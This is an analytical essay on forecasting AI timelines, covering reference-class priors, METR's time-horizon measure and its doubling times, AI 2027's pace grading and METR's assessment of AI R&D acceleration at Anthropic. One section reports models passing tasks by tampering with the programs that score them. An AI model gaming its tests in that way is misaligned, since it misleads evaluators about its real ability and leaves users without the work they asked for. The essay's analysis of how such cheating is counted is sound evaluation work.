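Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'. People cited this result for four years as a reason to ignore AI experts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that it came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

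Another approach is to treat AGI as an ambitious research goal and ask how often such goals succeed. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, does this. It treats each year since the field began in 1956 as an attempt. If p is the chance of success that someone should have given the first year, and n years have passed without success, a standard formula gives the chance of success within the next k years:

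> k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

With 70 years of failure and a ten-year forecast, the result depends heavily on p.

| Chance given to the first year | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 12% |

Davidson preferred about 1 in 300, based on comparisons with other research goals and important inventions, and considered 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 defensible. He also tried measuring attempts in researchers' effort or computing power instead of years, which raises the probability because both have grown fast. His central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036.

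The objection to this method is that several reference classes are reasonable and they give very different answers. AGI could belong with technologies that researchers promised for decades, such as fusion power, or with trends that kept beating official projections, such as solar. Drug forecasters face the same problem on a smaller scale, but they can test each class on hundreds of past drugs and keep the one that scores best, whereas AGI forecasters have no past cases to test on. The method also deliberately ignores what today's systems can do, so a forecaster has to adjust the starting rate so much that it has little effect on the final forecast. It is still a useful check on someone who claims near certainty in either direction, since she should be able to say what evidence moved her so far from a few per cent.

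Smaller AI questions do have reference classes. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A forecaster could start from that rate for a new benchmark and adjust for how badly current models do on it. But she would need a list of all the benchmarks released, including those that developers ignored. A benchmark often becomes "leading" because models are making progress on it, so counting only the famous ones would make saturation look faster than it usually is.

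## METR's time horizon and the AI 2027 forecasts

METR, the Berkeley organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can complete. Unlike a benchmark score, which can't go above 100%, this measure has no upper limit. METR's chart of these lengths has become an obsession for AI researchers and investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The AI Futures Project relied on METR's data to estimate dates for *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress.

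### How METR measures a horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can and records their times, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.

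METR then runs each AI model on the tasks, six times per task, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply the success rate falls each time t doubles. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve crosses 80%.

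On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. A curve through these two points gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

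A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be far above or below 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

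### Values and doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
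| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised some recent values by up to 20%, so the later January figures in the table are probably a little high.

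*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger set of tasks, the doubling time is 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A forecaster therefore has to choose how far back to look. The period since 2024 is the most relevant if progress has permanently sped up, but it contains the fewest models.

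### When would a model reach one work-month?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about longer timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. A 50% horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours, would be a natural threshold for this. From the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, a model would need

> log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

| Doubling time | Days from February 2026 | Threshold reached |
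|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 | January 2027 |
| 131 days | 498 | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 745 | February 2028 |

The three dates span 13 months, and each is calculated as if the 12-hour figure were exact. At 131 days per doubling, the date is November 2027 if the calculation starts from the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, and July 2026 if it starts from the top. To turn these dates into probabilities, a forecaster would need a model of the errors, such as the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for solar costs.

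METR's tasks could not have shown whether any model had crossed this threshold. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. METR's measure has no maximum score, but it saturated because METR had too few hard tasks. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%.

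METR released a time horizon update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about one work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours when it came out in September, a model would reach 167 hours around April 2027 at that rate.

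That date falls between the first two in the table, but it is based on different tasks. Someone who wrote a question in early 2026 about "METR's 50% time horizon" would now have to decide whether the new tasks count.

### When the tasks change

The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much this decision can matter. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. A question about whether GPT-5 had a three-hour horizon would have resolved "no" with the old tasks and "yes" with the new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days.

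*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new task sets. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rise 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, so a model whose horizon is ten times another's on the old tasks would have a horizon about 16 times as long as the other's on the new tasks.

This difference, which comes from the choice of tasks, explains most of the apparent speed-up between the two versions of METR's trend. Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 turns 165 days into 137 and 109 days into 90, close to METR's new figures of 131 and 89. METR similarly thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

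The 1.206 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Costa's calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, although they had wide intervals of their own. He estimates that it would take about 31 models measured on both sets to reliably detect a 10% difference in slope.

Costa's audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, also shows how little data there is for forecasts based on computing power. Of the 62 systems he selected, only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR horizon. Companies have mostly stopped disclosing compute for closed models, and in his sample it was missing for every closed model from 2026. None of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a horizon. That gap is partly due to his choice of records, because METR had measured several open-weight models on its older tasks.

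METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Costa calculates that the results were as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had contributed equal shares. METR's 52 results share the same tasks and curve fitting, so, like linked forecasting questions, they provide much less evidence than 52 independent results would.

Even with a fixed set of tasks, one doubling can be much harder than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It finds that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily beyond that. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,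 although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also scored better than METR's on held-out results under proper scoring rules.

The 89-day figure warrants caution because part of the growth since 2024 came at short horizons, where gains were easy. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes. A forecaster who extends the 89-day rate to 167 hours may be assuming that gains will stay as easy at longer horizons.

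### Does cheating count?

A model can pass a task by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

| Estimated horizon | 24-hour threshold | 167-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Fails | Fails |
| 71 hours | Passes | Fails |
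| Over 270 hours | Passes | Passes |

A model's time horizon is lowest if cheating runs count as failures, higher if they are left out, and highest if they count as successes. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the tasks honestly if it had been forced to. Leaving them out can make the model look too capable, because it may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting them as successes is hardest to defend, since the user doesn't get the work they asked for.

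The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. A question about time horizons therefore needs a rule for how to treat cheating, and questions written before models cheated this often probably lack one.

### Whose hours, and which tasks?

The human times are also uncertain. METR uses only successful attempts and relies on estimates for some tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the timed people were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, since an error that affects all tasks equally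 doesn't change the slope.

A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the work-month date by about five months at the middle rate. The slope could also change if METR gave its longer tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

The people METR times also know little about a project when they begin, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because someone who already knows the project would often be faster. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

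Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the sample of people is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. Software scores the results, the tasks don't involve working with others, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR had already listed these differences from real work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Witkin is right that the chart can't support claims about jobs in general, but it shows large and fairly consistent gains on one kind of work.

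The November update included some tasks that are harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a week-long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers and still do poorly on a shorter task that takes judgement.

Questions that resolve on METR's results also depend on which models METR chooses to measure. It doesn't promise to test every major model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured. A question could resolve "no" because METR had not had time to test a model, and few other groups could check the results it does publish. METR is funded mainly by philanthropies, but AI companies give it free computing credits, and its office is one floor below the AI Futures Project. None of this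 shows bias, but Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

A better version of the work-month question might be:

> By 31 December 2027, METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for an AI model. METR must consider the tasks reliable at that length, and runs in which the model cheats count as failures. If METR has no such tasks by then, the platform annuls the question.

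This wording still leaves METR free to choose the tasks. But the forecasters at least know that in advance and can allow for it.

### LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026

LEAP's forecast of task length was for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and a model had nearly matched it by May. One more doubling of the best horizon would exceed the forecast, and the November results suggest that this has probably happened. The question hasn't resolved yet, and the result could depend on whether the resolver accepts METR's new tasks.

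According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. The experts forecast the 80% horizon, so comparing their forecast with a 50% figure would make their error look much larger than it was.

### Horizons on real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar data from the company's own work, measuring how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

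These figures can give a rough time horizon. If we treat each range as a single length (its geometric midpoint) and draw METR's kind of curve through the two points, we get:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents had become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The calculation is crude, since two points determine the curve exactly and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools, also puts the October 80% horizon at 16 minutes. He gives about nine minutes for Google.

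Naam argues that charts based on METR's data badly mislead people about AI's real abilities. He extends METR's trend using a general index of AI capability and gets an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds the gap is growing.

These comparisons use extrapolated horizons, so part of the gap could come from the extrapolation. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. The success rate also depends on the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Even so, a gap of more than 30 times is too large to ignore when using METR's chart to predict when AI will take over AI research.

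### From a superhuman coder to an automated coder

*AI 2027* made that kind of prediction. Its first major milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. Its forecasting supplement specified that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 of these agents for every human research engineer, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In the scenario, this system arrives in March 2027.

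The AI Futures Project later switched from forecasting a superhuman coder to forecasting an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding for a company trying to build AGI. This is an easier standard, because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times as fast. Comparing the old date for a superhuman coder with a new date for an automated coder would therefore make a delay look smaller than it was.

People outside the company would struggle to see when either milestone had happened. METR's horizon serves as a proxy. The forecasters choose the horizon that they think an automated coder would need, then estimate when models will reach it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, at first thought it would need a horizon of three years, and later lowered this to one. The change removes

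> log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings

Kokotajlo's revised opinion about what an automated coder needs makes the forecast date about five, seven or ten months earlier if the time horizon doubles steadily every 89, 131 or 196 days, respectively. A reader who saw only the new date might think that AI had progressed faster than expected, but this part of the shift came entirely from his change of opinion. He may well be right, but METR's data can't show whether an AI with a one-year horizon could replace a company's programmers.

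The shift would be smaller if the doublings themselves were speeding up, as the AI Futures Project thinks they may. Its argument is that a model needs many new skills to go from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, but few to go from one-year tasks to two-year tasks. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

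> 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Under this assumption, the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. An infinite horizon here would only mean that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, so it is less absurd than it sounds. The more serious problem is that a small change in the 10% changes the date a lot. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the total would be 80 months, about twice as long. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that becomes infinite, though the acceleration since 2024 may be some evidence for the AI Futures Project's view.

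### Grading a scenario by its pace

The authors of *AI 2027* have graded their predictions by comparing real progress with the scenario's. They first estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. For a single measure, pace can be defined as

> pace = time the scenario allowed for the progress made so far / time that actually passed

In a LessWrong thread by tdo, a commenter noted in 2025 that the AI 2027 chart showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against AI 2027's model of accelerating growth. As the commenter expected, no model reached four hours in 2025, but Mythos Preview did in spring 2026. That took roughly 12 months from AI 2027's publication, instead of the nine forecast. Progress on this measure was therefore about 75% as fast as predicted.

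A pace of 75% means that events are unfolding at three-quarters of the scenario's speed, not that 75% of the predictions were correct. If the whole scenario runs at a constant 75%, the superhuman coder arrives in autumn 2027 instead of March 2027. At 65%, it arrives in March 2028. But a constant pace is a strong assumption, because the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. A slow start could delay the point at which AI begins to help much, or the later stages could run as fast as in the scenario once they began.

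The result can also depend on the scale. Another commenter in the same thread pointed out that the scenario required, by the end of August 2025, a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario was published, and it had reached only 75%. That is 11 of the expected 21 percentage points, or 52% of the expected gain. On a logistic scale, where each point counts for more as the score approaches 100%, it is 45%. An average over many measures involves many such choices, including how much weight to give each measure.

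A scoring rule requires probabilities, which a scenario doesn't provide. Suppose two forecasters, C and D, both have the end of 2025 as their central date for an 80% time horizon of four hours. C is certain that a model will reach it exactly then, while D spreads her probability over later dates.

| By the end of | C's probability | D's probability | Happened by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.00 | 0.50 | No |
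| June 2026 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Yes |
| December 2026 | 1.00 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Ranked probability score | 1.00 | 0.36 | |

Both forecasters would get the same grade for pace, but D's score is much better because she allowed for a delay. A sceptic who had given 5%, 15% and 35% would have scored 1.15, worse than either of them, even though she was right about 2025. *AI 2027* could be scored this way only if it had published a probability for each measure and date in advance. The scenario presented the course of events judged most likely, so its events could happen late without the full forecasts behind it being badly wrong.

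### Ahead of schedule and behind it

Critics and supporters of *AI 2027* can point to different measures. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that its authors had warned of a possible gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, and have since updated their forecasts. Witkin reports that they defend their reliance on METR's tasks as the best available benchmark for predicting when very capable AI will arrive. That could be true even if the benchmark is a poor guide, because the alternatives could be worse.

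thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) His evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

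These two comparisons are compatible because Naam looks at the length of tasks and thezvi at the speed of research. The scenario measured speed by comparing algorithmic progress with what a company would achieve without AI's help. METR instead compared Anthropic's recent progress with its past progress, and that comparison could show a doubling for reasons other than AI.

METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said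 it meant to remove information that could help its competitors. METR gave little weight to one piece of evidence that did become public, informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

The assessment is also relevant to a threshold Anthropic set for itself. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached this point.

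METR's main measurement is very close to the threshold of a twofold speed-up. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If only 80% of the extra speed came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The result also depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index normally rises by 12 points a year but rose by only 10 in the baseline period, a rate of 19 points is a 1.9-fold speed-up over the baseline period but a 1.6-fold speed-up over the normal rate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the threshold has already been crossed, but a reader who requires a twofold speed-up from AI alone could reasonably disagree.
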